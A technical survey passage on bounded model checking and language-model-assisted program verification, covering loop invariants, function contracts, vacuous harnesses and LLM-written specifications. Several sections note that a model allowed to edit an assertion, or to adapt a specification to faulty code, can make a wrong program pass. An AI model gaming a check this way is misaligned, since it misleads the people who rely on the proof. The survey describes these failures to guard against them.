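The most thorough test with a bounded checker so far is of VerIbMC, which Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, built around ESBMC. This program is adapted from theirs, with the limit raised from ten to a million so that unrolling the loop is impractical:

```c
int x = 1;
int y = nondet_int();
while (x <= 1000000) {
    y = 1000000 - x;
    x++;
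}
assert(y < 1000000);
```

VerIbMC first runs ESBMC alone on the program. It then compares variables with one another and with the constants in the code, and keeps every comparison that ESBMC proves to be an invariant. Here it would find that `x` is at least 1, which is too weak to prove the assertion. It uses a language model only after this step. Suppose the model's candidate invariant is that `y` is 0 and that either `x` is 1 or `x + y` is 1,000,001. ESBMC rejects this because `y` can have any value at the start. VerIbMC then tests the two parts separately, and the second passes. When the loop ends, `x` is more than a million, so `x + y` must be 1,000,001 and `y` is at most 0, which proves the assertion.

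Pirzada and colleagues tested VerIbMC on 520 problems with five models that run on a single server. They left out 21 problems in which overflow was unavoidable. The best configuration proved 431 of the remaining 499, or 86 percent. The table shows how many it proved in each group, alongside ESBMC's k-induction, the conventional verifier CPAchecker, and the published results for LaM4Inv:

| Problems | ESBMC k-induction | CPAchecker | LaM4Inv | VerIbMC |
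|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Inv (133) | 71 | 97 | 133 | 133 |
| From a verification contest (99) | 14 | 55 | 95 | 94 |
| From a synthesis contest (84) | 13 | 46 | 81 | 78 |
| Non-linear arithmetic (50) | 4 | 8 | 29 | 41 |
| Wider selection from the verification contest (154) | 43 | 76 | not run | 85 |

The last row is the most informative because it covers a wider selection of programs, including ones with arrays, pointers and nested loops. VerIbMC proved 85 of these problems and CPAchecker 76. The lead was larger on the first four groups, at 346 to 206, but earlier researchers had restricted those groups to programs that their tools could process, mostly single loops over whole numbers. All the problems are public, so the models may have been trained on some of the programs and their invariants. Pirzada and colleagues did not measure this.

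Simple comparisons of variables and constants settled 75 problems without a call to a language model, while 248 needed at least one invariant from a model. The comparisons raised the weakest model's total from 307 to 342 but the strongest model's only from 428 to 431, because the strongest model could find the same facts by itself. When a model solved a problem, it succeeded on the first attempt 65 percent of the time. Showing the models ESBMC's counterexamples did not improve their next attempts and often made them worse, perhaps because the prompts became too long.

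#### Training on spoiled invariants

King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, trained small models for this task. They used Dafny, a language whose verifier does not unroll loops to a bound and so usually needs an invariant for each loop. An invariant must meet the same three conditions in Dafny.

King and Koutavas planted errors in invariants, whereas the Java experiments planted them in programs. They took programs that Dafny had verified and altered an invariant, for example by changing "the index is at most the length of the list" to "the index is less than the length of the list". The altered invariant fails for an empty list before the loop begins, and for any list after the last iteration. They recorded Dafny's error message and trained the model to produce the original invariant from the altered one and the message. They also trained it on programs with an invariant removed.

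The test used 472 programs that Dafny cannot verify without their loop invariants. With one attempt per function, training raised a small Gemma model's success rate from 8.1 to 50.8 percent and a small Qwen model's from 9.3 to 53.6 percent. With five attempts and Dafny's feedback, the trained models reached only 53.6 and 54.4 percent. The programs kept all their other annotations, including the hints that Dafny uses to prove termination, so the models did not have to write a complete proof. King and Koutavas trained each configuration once, so small differences between configurations are unreliable.

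#### Contracts for whole functions

A proof can also fail because the program is too large, even if every loop is manageable. *ConVer* (Pirzada, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write function *contracts*, which state what a function requires, what it guarantees, and which variables it may change. ESBMC then checks the whole program with every call replaced by the function's contract, and checks each function's code against its own contract. The whole-program check fails if a contract guarantees too little, and the function's check fails if its contract guarantees more than the code delivers. ConVer uses the model to generate loop invariants only where a bounded check of a function is not enough.

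| Programs | Share proved, by model |
|---|---|
| 45 short exercises | 82–96% |
| 6 from a parser for security certificates | 33–50% |
| 11 with recursion or demanding loops | 55–64% |
| 24 translated models of 1,998 to 4,328 lines | 46–62% |

ESBMC without contracts proved 42 percent of the translated models in the same time, so contracts helped there. These figures come from single runs, and some of the proofs don't cover inputs of every size. Pirzada and colleagues replaced dynamic memory with fixed arrays and limited some inputs to six or eight elements to keep the recursive and loop-heavy programs manageable.

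The studies used different checkers and programs, so comparing their percentages does not show which method is better. All the 2026 tests used small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current models might do better.

### Why a wrong invariant is harmless

A proof can use a language model's suggestions even though language models make mistakes, because the proof depends only on the three conditions, and the solver checks those itself.

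If the assertion in the even-number loop is changed to the false claim that `x` is never 8, no statement a model proposes can pass all three tests. "`x` is odd" is false at the start, so it fails the first. "`x` is less than 8" is true at the start but fails the second test, because the loop takes `x` from 6 to 8. "`x` is even" passes the first two tests but fails the third, because 8 is even. Any statement that passes the first two tests is true in every state the program reaches, including the one where `x` is 8, so it cannot also imply that `x` is not 8.

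A bad suggestion therefore wastes time. VerIbMC allowed ten minutes per problem, and the longest successful search took 171 rounds. Bad suggestions can also prevent a proof. In ConVer, malformed contracts from Claude Haiku 4.5 were included in the examples meant to guide the model's later attempts. With Haiku, ConVer proved 37 of the 45 short exercises with this feedback and 39 without it, but each setup was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

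The guarantee depends on the solver checking every suggestion. If a tool assumed without checking that `x` is odd at the top of the loop, it would discard the only real run, which starts at 0, and every assertion would pass. ConVer has a similar gap. A contract lists the memory that a function changes, but ESBMC cannot handle the entries for memory changed through pointer parameters, so ConVer deletes them and nothing checks them. A mistake in those entries could lead ConVer to accept a false property.

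The property must also stay fixed. A model that may edit the assertion can replace "never 8" with "never 9" and obtain a valid proof of the wrong claim. King and Koutavas prevent this by inserting only the model's invariants and leaving the program and its specification unchanged. BMC-Agent also lets its models propose preconditions, and a precondition that excludes inputs the program receives can make a faulty function pass. Sun and colleagues therefore test each change to a precondition before accepting it, and claim only bounded results.

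Even when the property is fixed and the invariant has been checked, the proof holds only for the program as encoded. If `x` starts at 0 and grows by 3 at each step instead of 2, and integers have no maximum, the invariant "`x` is a multiple of 3" proves that `x` is never 7. But a 32-bit unsigned `x` wraps round at $2^{32}$, which is not a multiple of 3, so `x` does not always remain a multiple of 3. It equals 7 after 2,863,311,533 steps. Of VerIbMC's 431 successes, 14 hold only for integers without a maximum, and Pirzada and colleagues did not check for overflow in their evaluation.

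## The assumptions and specifications a check takes on trust

An invariant removes the limit on the length of a run, but the proof still depends on the preconditions, the stubs and the property, and the checker tests none of these. An assumption that is too strict can make the checker miss a fault without any warning, while one that is too loose may cause a false alarm, which somebody can investigate.

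### How a fault disappears

A precondition can be too narrow, like the `n <= 8` that lets the faulty `fill` pass. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) found a worse case in FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices. The project's harness for the code that processes incoming TCP packets fixed the packet length at an invalid value, so the check reached only 10.76 percent of the code and could not detect faults in the rest.

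A stub can behave too well. Suppose a program gets its memory from a function that returns a null pointer when none is left, and the person writing the harness replaces that function with this one:

```c
char *get_buffer(unsigned size) {
    char *p = malloc(size);
    __CPROVER_assume(p != NULL);
    return p;
}
```

The assumption removes every run in which the allocation fails. If a caller doesn't test for null, the real program may crash when memory runs out, but the check still passes. In harnesses that Amusuo and colleagues wrote themselves, 55 percent of the assumptions about variables were of this kind, stating that some pointer is not null. Many of these are justified because the callers do supply a valid pointer, but CBMC accepts the unjustified ones too.

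A property can be too weak. If the only requirement on a sorting function is that its output is in order, a function that replaces every element with 0 satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

### Vacuous checks

Assumptions can also contradict each other, as in the second of these three lines:

```c
unsigned n = nondet_uint();
__CPROVER_assume(n < 5 && n > 10);
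fill(n);
```

No number is both below 5 and above 10, so CBMC drops every run before the call to `fill`. The original, faulty `fill` then passes, as would any other function with any other property. No state satisfies the initial condition $I(s_0)$, so the formula is unsatisfiable whatever the rest of it contains. This is a *vacuous check*, one that passes because its assumptions exclude the cases it should test. Unwinding assertions don't help, because they too can fail only if a run reaches them.

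The contradiction is obvious here because both halves are on one line. It is harder to spot if the harness requires a packet length of at least 20 and a stub in another file assumes that the length it returns is at most 16. Each assumption may look reasonable to the person who wrote it.

A quick way to check that some run reaches the end of the harness is to add `assert(0)` there, which always fails, and run CBMC again. CBMC should now report a violation. If it still reports success, no run it examined reached the end. This can happen when the assumptions contradict each other, or when a loop bound cuts off every run and unwinding assertions are off. The test doesn't detect assumptions that exclude only some runs. If the harness assumes `n == 3`, for example, the added assertion fails as expected, even though CBMC has checked only one value of `n`.

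Planting a fault in the code is a more demanding test of a check. If somebody deletes the line that repaired `fill`, a useful check should fail. With the precondition `n <= 8`, this check passes with or without the line. The same method exposes weak properties. If a planted fault makes a sorting function overwrite one element of its sorted output with the element next to it, the output is still in order, and a check that tests only the order will still pass.

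Coverage is a third source of warning. CBMC and Kani can report which lines at least one permitted run executes, and Amusuo and colleagues point out that such a report would have revealed the mistake in the FreeRTOS harness. But a line may run many times without ever receiving the input that makes it fail. For example, when `n = 1`, the faulty `fill` runs every line without overflowing.

### Known faults in four operating systems

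Amusuo and colleagues also measured how many faults careful harnesses miss. They took 89 memory faults that the maintainers of FreeRTOS and three similar systems (Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT) had fixed, and one author put them back, mostly by removing or disabling the checks that had fixed them. The other authors, who knew which functions were faulty but not what the faults were, wrote 73 *unit proofs*, harnesses that each check one function together with some of the functions it calls.

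They began with a bound of 1 on every loop and raised it only where some line remained unexecuted. If CBMC reported a violation that depended on an unknown input or function, they added the weakest assumption that removed it and then looked for code that could break the assumption. These were the results:

| Outcome | Faults |
|---|---|
| Found by the unit proof as first written | 66 |
| Found after raising a bound | 5 |
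| Found after adding another source file | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The five faults that needed a higher bound show the weakness of line coverage. Four of them involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. One pass through the copying loop executes its lines, so the method gave no reason to raise the bound, but the buffer overflows only when the string is longer than the buffer. Two of the faults in the last row came from unsafe uses of the C function `sprintf`, which CBMC does not support.

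The people who wrote the unit proofs knew that every function they received had a fault, which may have made them more persistent than programmers checking ordinary code. But they also found 19 new faults. The median unit proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run.

An assumption that removes a violation from the check's results hides a real fault if the rest of the program can break the assumption. Amusuo and colleagues had no automatic way to rule this out, so they used their experience to judge which assumptions were unlikely to hold and concentrated on those.

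### Two thousand checks in working projects

Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied the checks that open-source projects run. From 457 suitable projects, they selected 12 that use CBMC and 12 that use Kani, preferring popular and mature ones. The selection includes Firecracker, several parts of FreeRTOS and Amazon's encryption library s2n-tls. The selected projects contain 2,005 artefacts, each a harness with its source files, settings and any function contracts. People seem to have written most of the artefacts, since only 5.2 percent, from three projects, showed signs of help from AI.

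Kolyakov and colleagues used scripts to count the assumptions in each artefact and a language model to sort the properties into categories. One author defined the categories and decided the unclear cases. The team then ran every artefact, at first with limits of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory.

| Artefacts with | CBMC (1,320) | Kani (685) | All (2,005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one precondition | 78.7% | 32.7% | 63% |
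| at least one stub or substituted contract | 44.8% | 5.0% | 31.2% |
| an explicit loop bound | 68.9% | 25.3% | 54% |

The harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines and one precondition. Among artefacts that set a loop bound, the median of each artefact's largest bound is two, which in `cbmc` lets the loop body run once.

Such a small bound is less concerning because every project used unwinding assertions, which fail if a run allowed by the harness exceeds the bound. The more important restriction may be in the harness itself, such as a precondition that allows only very short inputs. Kolyakov and colleagues could not determine whether the projects' assumptions were sufficient for the properties or mainly kept the checks fast.

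The properties that projects check depend heavily on the tools' default settings. The CBMC projects used 96.9 percent of the default checks and 52.8 percent of the optional ones. The Kani projects used all the defaults and none of the optional checks. Only two of the CBMC projects checked for memory leaks. FreeRTOS used an older version of CBMC and so lacked some checks that newer versions turn on by default. Two of the 12 CBMC projects defined no properties of their own, so their checks covered general errors such as illegal memory accesses but not whether any function computes the right answer.

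#### Thirty-five faulty specifications

Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, spread over ten projects. In 24 of them the property itself was wrong. This assertion, with shortened names, comes from s2n-tls:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

One assertion should check that `*dest` is the number formed by a high byte and a low byte. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion compares only the low byte with `*dest` and then combines the result with the shifted high byte. If the high byte is not 0, the expression is non-zero, which C treats as true. With a high byte of 1 and a low byte of 2, the correct value of `*dest` is 258, but the assertion would also accept 0. Five harnesses had errors of this kind. Eight others were supposed to check that a function leaves data unchanged, but they saved the address of the data instead of its contents,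 so they compared the data with itself. Three used `=`, which assigns a value, instead of `==`, which compares two values.

In the other 11 harnesses, a condition excluded the wrong cases. One such condition, in a Rust library for x86-64 processors, is true when an address differs from $A$ or from $B$, where $A$ and $B$ are different numbers. Every address differs from at least one of them, so the condition is always true. The harness for normal operation assumes the condition is false, which excludes every input and makes the check vacuous.

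Of the 35 faulty harnesses, 34 passed. They make up 1.7 percent of all the artefacts, but the true share is probably higher because the count includes only errors that a language model flagged and an author confirmed.

None of the 2,005 artefacts reported a violated property, as expected, since projects normally fix a fault when they find it and keep the check. The study therefore cannot show how many faults these checks have found or missed.

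#### Coverage of a harness and of a project

The median artefact executed 98 percent of the lines it could reach, and 45 percent of artefacts executed all of them. Only 124 of the 1,781 artefacts with coverage data executed less than half. About half of these used fixed inputs or settings that left other paths unexplored, and 46 had low figures only because of how the tool counted lines. Another eight were vacuous because execution stopped before reaching the assertions.

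Coverage of whole projects was much lower. The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions each, but no project's checks executed code in more than 264. Larger projects tended to have a smaller share of their functions covered (rank correlation −0.85). Materialize, a database with more than a million lines of code, has six artefacts. A user can therefore infer very little about a particular function from the project's use of Kani. They would need to know whether a harness calls that function, and with which inputs.

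### Between an Alloy model and the code

Alloy checks a description of a program, and the program may differ from it. Zave's proof that the repaired Chord works doesn't cover an implementation that leaves out one of the repair steps. Binary search is a correct design, but the bug Bloch reported came from the limited size of Java's integers, which a description of the design might well omit. An accurate description can also become inaccurate when the code changes.

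*Finding Bugs in Software with a Constraint Solver* (Vaziri-Farahani, 2004) describes a tool that translates Java code directly into Alloy, which avoids the need for a handwritten model of the program. The user supplies the property and limits the number of loop iterations and the number of objects of each class. The tool returns either a run of the code that violates the property or the word "inconclusive", a more cautious message than CBMC's "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The prototype handled only part of Java. Users could replace called methods with specifications, which need as much care as stubs.

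### The compiler, the hardware and the checker

CBMC analyses source code, but the computer runs machine code. The compiler that translates one into the other can contain errors, and it may make a different choice from CBMC where the C standard allows several. A check with 32-bit integers doesn't cover a device on which `int` has 16 bits. Hardware can also fail, for instance when a memory cell changes its value without being written to, and an ordinary check assumes that this never happens.

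The checker is a large program, and its clean results require more trust than its counterexamples. If the solver finds a violation, anyone can put the values into the formula and confirm that they satisfy it, but there are no values to try if it reports that no solution exists. Some SAT solvers can write out a proof that the formula has no solution, which a much simpler program can check. That proof concerns only the formula, so it would not reveal a mistake in the translation from C to the formula.

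In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and others reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. None was in the distributed protocols. The faults came from violated assumptions, mostly at the boundary between the verified code and the unverified code around it, which suggests that errors of this kind are most likely there. Finding these faults required testing the assumptions, because the proofs already covered runs of any length and a deeper search would not have exposed them.

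### When a language model writes the specification

A language model can write a harness, a property or an entire Alloy description within seconds. Short, standard formulas seem to be the easiest. In *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on 11 well-known properties of graphs and relations, such as "no element is related to itself". For each property, the models had to write 20 different formulas from an English description, write 20 that were equivalent to a given formula, and fill the gaps in an incomplete one. Hong and colleagues report that both models generally did well without special training for Alloy.

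They judged each answer by asking Alloy for a world in which it differs from a reference formula, and they describe this check as using the default scope of three. At that scope, a wrong answer can pass. Take this formula for a graph without cycles:

```alloy
all n: Node | n not in n.link + n.link.link + n.link.link.link
```

One formula meant to rule out cycles in a graph excludes only paths of one, two or three steps that return to their starting node. Every cycle in a graph of up to three nodes contains such a path, so Alloy finds no difference between this formula and the correct one when it checks graphs of that size. On a ring of four nodes, the formula is true even though the graph has a cycle. This comparison also requires a correct formula, which a user who needs a new specification doesn't have. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the language models may have memorised solutions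 to such basic properties.

Describing a whole program is harder. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents Model-Bench, which tests language models on writing TLA+ descriptions of 400 short Python programs from public coding tests. With two worked examples in the prompt and at most three attempts per program, the best model produced descriptions that the TLA+ checker accepted for 66.25 percent of the programs. The paper also measured what share of the states in hand-corrected reference versions appeared in the accepted descriptions. The highest average was 49.55 percent.

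That second score may be too low, because a good description can leave out steps that the reference includes. Rewriting the Python programs as explicit state machines raised the best score to 68.54 percent, but the checker accepted fewer descriptions. The models tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, are also well behind current ones. Still, the gap between the two scores is a reason not to treat a description as accurate just because the checker accepts it.

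#### Specifications that repeat the code

If a language model derives the specification from the code, the specification can contain the code's own mistakes. Here is a function, with a simplified name, from a study by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*:

```c
int cells(int n) { return 2*n*(n-1) + 1; }
```

A program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that starts as a single cell and gains a border of adjacent cells at each step. GPT-5.5, which received only the code, wrote the specification that the result equals `2*n*(n-1)+1`. The program passes because the specification restates the code. If the programmer had typed `n+1` instead of `n-1`, a specification copied from the code would require `2*n*(n+1)+1`, and the program would still pass, although it would return 5 for the first figure instead of 1.

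When GPT-5.5 also received the written requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does. That specification could have exposed the mistake, but the verifier failed to prove it even for the correct program, because the proof needs induction. (A bounded checker could compare the two definitions for every `n` up to 100 without induction.)

Wang and colleagues had three language models write specifications for C programs from programming contests, then used Frama-C, a tool that proves properties without a loop bound, to try to prove that the programs met them. On correct programs, 22.7 percent of attempts produced a proof when the specification was derived from the code alone, and 18.5 percent when it was based on both the code and the requirement. A developer who chooses the method with the most successful proofs would therefore choose the code-only one, which cannot detect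 a misunderstanding of the requirement.

Wang and colleagues then gave the models 903 faulty programs together with the requirements, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A faithful specification should make the proof fail. The table shows how many specifications let the faulty program pass, and why:

| Model | Valid specifications | Faulty program passed | Specification followed the fault | Specification too weak |
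|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

Most proofs failed even for correct programs, so the low pass rate for faulty programs has to be compared with the rate for correct ones. Across the three models, 18.5 percent of attempts on correct programs passed, as did 6.8 percent of attempts on faulty ones. If half of all programs were correct, about 73 percent of those that passed would be correct. The simplest programs, which had no branches or loops, were the easiest to prove, but passing was a less reliable sign that they were correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 60 percent of the correct ones passed and so did 40 percent of the faulty ones.

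A failed proof was no better evidence that the specification was right. The specification matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs, judging by its behavior on test cases. This classification agreed only moderately with human reviewers and left many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications unclassified. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so better results may be possible.

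Feedback from the verifier helped only modestly. With feedback and a prompt that told the model to consider the requirement first, the share of successful attempts on correct programs rose from 18.5 to 24.3 percent. On faulty programs, the share of faithful specifications rose from 25.0 to 29.5 percent, but GPT-5.5's share peaked after the first round of repairs and then fell. When a proof fails, the code or the specification may be wrong, and a model that can change only the specification may adapt it to the faulty code.

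Informal reasoning did better in the same study. On a subset of the problems, GPT-5.5 traced each program in ordinary English, using a method called HoarePrompt, and then judged whether it met the requirement. It accepted 87.5 percent of the correct programs and 6.4 percent of the faulty ones. On the full set, proofs using GPT-5.5's specifications succeeded for 25.2 percent of the correct programs and 3.7 percent of the faulty ones. Acceptance by the informal method was therefore stronger evidence that a program was correct.

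#### A fact in place of a check

The same problem can occur in Alloy. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) asked GPT-4o for two Alloy descriptions of Flipper, a Python library that lets programs switch features on and off. GPT-4o based one on the documentation, which states that each feature flag has a unique name, and the other on the source code, which never checks whether a name is already in use.

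The description from the documentation made the uniqueness of flag names a condition that may be true or false. The one from the code made it a fact, so Alloy can never produce two flags with the same name, although the code doesn't prevent them.

Rashid and Malik had GPT-4o turn each description into ordinary tests of the library instead of running the Alloy Analyzer. In all three runs, the tests based on the documentation included one that created the same flag twice and expected an error, which the library did not raise. The tests based on the code all passed. So did 37 tests that GPT-4o wrote directly from the documentation, without Alloy, in each of three runs.

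The sentence about unique names doesn't specify what should happen when somebody creates the same flag twice. The library might reject the request or replace the old flag, and either would keep the names unique. Rashid and Malik consider the behaviour a bug but had not yet reported it to the maintainers. They tested only one other library, a data validator called Cerberus. The code was the more useful source there and led to two additional tests. Cerberus passed every test from both descriptions.

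#### Requirements that leave the answer open

Writing a specification from the requirements avoids copying the code but doesn't help if the requirements are incomplete. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, examined about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on a set of difficult Python tasks. More than 80 percent were visible in a plain-English description of what the code does. Of these, 44 to 47 percent arose because the prompt left something open and the model made a plausible choice that the user did not want, such as returning a default value instead of reporting an error. A model that writes a specification from the same prompt has to fill the same gap and may make the same choice.

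Yuan and colleagues therefore consult the user before running a check. Their system translates the generated code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules, and highlights the lines that may not match the prompt. After the user confirms or corrects these lines and the stated properties, a bounded checker for Python looks for violations.

On two sets of coding tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2 percent to 65.4–93.5 percent, depending on the model and the tasks. In these tests, a language model with access to the correct solution played the user. A smaller study with eight real participants and eight tasks found a pass rate between those of the simulated users for the two models. The gains come from both the user's corrections and the bounded check, so they don't show how much the check contributes once the property is right.

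## What bounded checking has found in code written by language models

Language models now write programs too large for most users to review line by line. VibeOS, the operating system from which Sun and colleagues adapted `read_u32`, has about 15,000 lines of C. In *FM-Agent*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) analysed several systems written by coding agents, the largest with 143,000 lines. The people who deploy such code rarely understand every function, so they would struggle to write specifications for it. The first large studies of generated code did not need specifications, because they relied on a checker's built-in checks, such as those for array bounds and arithmetic overflow.

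### Failure rates with nothing to compare them to

*The FormAI Dataset* (2023) describes 112,000 C programs generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. Each prompt combined one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited", so that the programs would differ. ESBMC checked each program with a loop bound of 1 and a 30-second limit, and reported violations in 57,389 of them, or 51 percent. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues, 2024) extended the collection to 331,000 programs from nine models and ran ESBMC in an unbounded setting. At least 62 percent of the programs failed verification, with little difference between models.

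According to *The FormAI Dataset*, a failed check makes it 100 percent certain that the program violates a property. This is true of the program as the checker encodes it, where the user may enter anything. For example, ESBMC reports that a program can overflow when it adds two numbers entered by the user. The sum does overflow if both numbers are near the upper limit, but whether that matters depends on what the program is for.

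Some of the other reports are doubtful even if the input can be anything. Tihanyi and colleagues count two buffer overflows in the same small program, in the calls that read the numbers, and say that both remained when they asked GPT-4 for a secure version. That version reads a number with `scanf("%d", &number1)`, which stores one integer in a variable made to hold one integer, so it is hard to see what could overflow. In the 2023 data, buffer overflows in `scanf` and a related function account for 88,049 of the 197,800 reported violations. Some of these are surely real, because `scanf` can also copy a word of any length into a fixed-size buffer, but the total doesn't separate them from the doubtful ones.

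The generated programs also exposed seven bugs in ESBMC itself, which its developers fixed.

Neither study checked code written by people, so failure rates of 51 and 62 percent don't show that language models write worse C than programmers do.

### Human and generated programs for the same tasks

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues made that comparison in *The Illusion of Safety* (2026). Their benchmark, VulBench-CPP, contains 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the other 1,695. All three models are much weaker than the best current ones, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about stronger models.

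They ran the programs on the contests' public test inputs with two sanitizers, which detect errors at run time. They also gave every program to ESBMC, with a loop bound of 10, a limit of 60 seconds, overflow checks on and unwinding assertions off. ESBMC returned these results:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Violation found | 2,058 |
| No violation within the bound | 1,501 |
| Out of time | 3,036 |
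| Could not parse the program | 2,315 |
| Other error | 8 |

ESBMC reached a verdict on only 39.9 percent of the programs. The share was 21.7 percent at first, mainly because ESBMC could not parse programs that included `bits/stdc++.h`, a header that loads the whole standard library and is common in contest code. The header appears in 84 percent of the human programs and in none of Gemma's. Mahmud and colleagues replaced that line and made two other small edits that leave the programs' behaviour unchanged, which raised the share of human programs with a verdict from 7.1 to 58.9 percent.

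The sanitizers and ESBMC ranked the two groups in opposite orders:

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs with a sanitizer report | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Programs with an ESBMC verdict that failed | 56.9% | 60.1% |

The gaps remain after a statistical adjustment for several programs addressing the same task. The models' programs had 2.15 times the odds of a sanitizer report (95 percent confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03), after a further adjustment for the share of tests each program passed. They had 0.75 times the odds of an ESBMC failure (0.61 to 0.92).

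Neither ranking shows who writes safer code. The contests had already accepted the human programs, while the models' programs were unfiltered first attempts. Among programs that ran at least one test, 75 percent of the human ones passed all their tests, against 19 percent of the models'. Among programs that passed every test, the order reverses, with sanitizer reports for 27 of 748 human programs and 14 of 764 from models. Mahmud and colleagues warn that the models' passing programs are a small, selected group, since they cover only the tasks that weak models could solve.

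The ESBMC ranking has different problems. ESBMC reached a verdict on 58.9 percent of the human programs but on only 33 to 39 percent of each model's, so the rates cover different shares of the two groups. ESBMC also allows any input, while a contest states the range of every number. A contestant who knows that $n$ is at most 100 can safely store it in an `int` and double it. Integer overflow accounts for 1,261 of the 2,058 failures, and many of those occur only on inputs that the task excludes.

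Sixty percent of the accepted human solutions failed ESBMC's check. That is about the same as the older figures for generated C programs, though the settings and the language differ.

#### What a pass was worth

The two methods mostly reported different programs. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers reported 657 and ESBMC reported 1,280, but only 120 were reported by both. Of the 537 programs that only the sanitizers reported, ESBMC had reached no verdict on 438 and had passed the other 99.

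Of the programs that ran a test, 2,162 had a verdict from ESBMC; 882 passed and 1,280 failed. The sanitizers found a fault in 99 of the programs that passed (11.2 percent) and in 120 of those that failed (9.4 percent). With these settings, a pass gave no indication that a program would run on its own test inputs without a memory error or an overflow. Leaving out the programs written by people does not change this.

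Searching deeper did not help within the time available. When Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC on the unedited programs with a bound of 20 and a limit of 120 seconds, it found violations in 832 programs instead of 1,103 and reached a verdict on 16.8 percent instead of 21.7 percent. Even with identical settings, two runs disagreed on more than 500 programs, because the load on the machine affects which checks finish in time.

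### A false alarm and a missed fault

Mahmud and colleagues work through two programs by Gemma, one that only ESBMC reported and one that only a sanitizer did. The first program begins like this, slightly shortened:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
for (int i = 0; i < n; ++i) cin >> x[i];
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d) { /* ... */ }
```

ESBMC's counterexample sets `n` to −2,147,483,648, the lowest `int`, so subtracting 1 in the last line overflows. Mahmud and colleagues present this as a fault that testing missed, though they acknowledge that the task excludes such an input.

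The real program would not reach the subtraction. The third line creates an array of `n` elements, and C++ converts its length to an unsigned number. On a 64-bit machine, −2,147,483,648 becomes $2^{64}-2^{31}$, or about 18 billion billion. An array of that many four-byte integers is larger than the machine's address space, so the library throws an exception and the program stops. ESBMC uses its own models of the standard library, and its model of `vector` apparently lets the run continue. The counterexample is therefore a false alarm for two reasons: the input cannot occur, and the encoding does not match the language. Replaying the counterexample would have revealed the mismatch at once.

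The other program repeatedly subtracts from a number its smallest divisor above 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 0:

```cpp
long long n;
cin >> n;
int count = 0;
while (n != 0) {
    long long d = -1;
    for (long long i = 2; i * i <= n; ++i)
        if (n % i == 0) { d = i; break; }
    if (d == -1) d = n;
    n -= d;
    count++;
}
```

ESBMC found no violation. On three of the eight test inputs, however, a sanitizer reported that `count` had overflowed.

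An even number loses 2 at every step and stays even, so it takes $n/2$ steps to reach 0. The counter exceeds the largest `int` when the loop runs $2^{31}$ times, which first happens at $n = 2^{32}$, or 4,294,967,296. With a loop bound of 10, ESBMC followed the loop to its end only for even numbers up to about 20. An unwinding assertion would have failed and prevented the clean result, but it would not have found the overflow. That would have required about two billion copies of the loop, which no solver could handle.

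The fault can be found with an invariant, without unrolling the loop. If $N$ is the even number that the user typed, then $n + 2\cdot\mathit{count} = N$ holds before and after every step. At the end $n$ is 0, so `count` should be $N/2$, which does not fit in an `int` once $N$ reaches $2^{32}$. Changing the type of `count` to `long long` repairs the program.

### Preparing a separate check for each function

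Mahmud and colleagues used the same settings for every program and no preconditions. Sun and colleagues' system, BMC-Agent, prepares a separate check for each function. It is designed so that agents, which are language models with specific tasks, make proposals and other parts of the system test them.

One agent drafts a contract for each function from the function's code and places where the program calls it. Another agent chooses the optional checks, the loop bounds, the time limit and which called functions CBMC should analyse in full. BMC-Agent replaces the other called functions with stubs that can return any value their contracts allow. Ordinary software then builds the harness from these choices, and CBMC runs the check.

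If CBMC finds a counterexample, BMC-Agent tests it against the real functions and the callers, then tries to replay it with a program that a third agent writes. If the counterexample is impossible, an agent proposes a stricter contract. BMC-Agent rejects a proposed precondition if the solver finds that a known caller can break it. Within its bounds, this test keeps a stricter precondition from hiding faults that a known caller can trigger, but the precondition may still hide a fault that only an outside caller could trigger.

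The solver also cannot determine whether an agent's loop bound is sufficient. BMC-Agent used CBMC 5.95.1, in which unwinding assertions were still optional. However, BMC-Agent does record a result as inconclusive if CBMC reports success but had no conditions to check.

#### From 3,670 counterexamples to 21 faults

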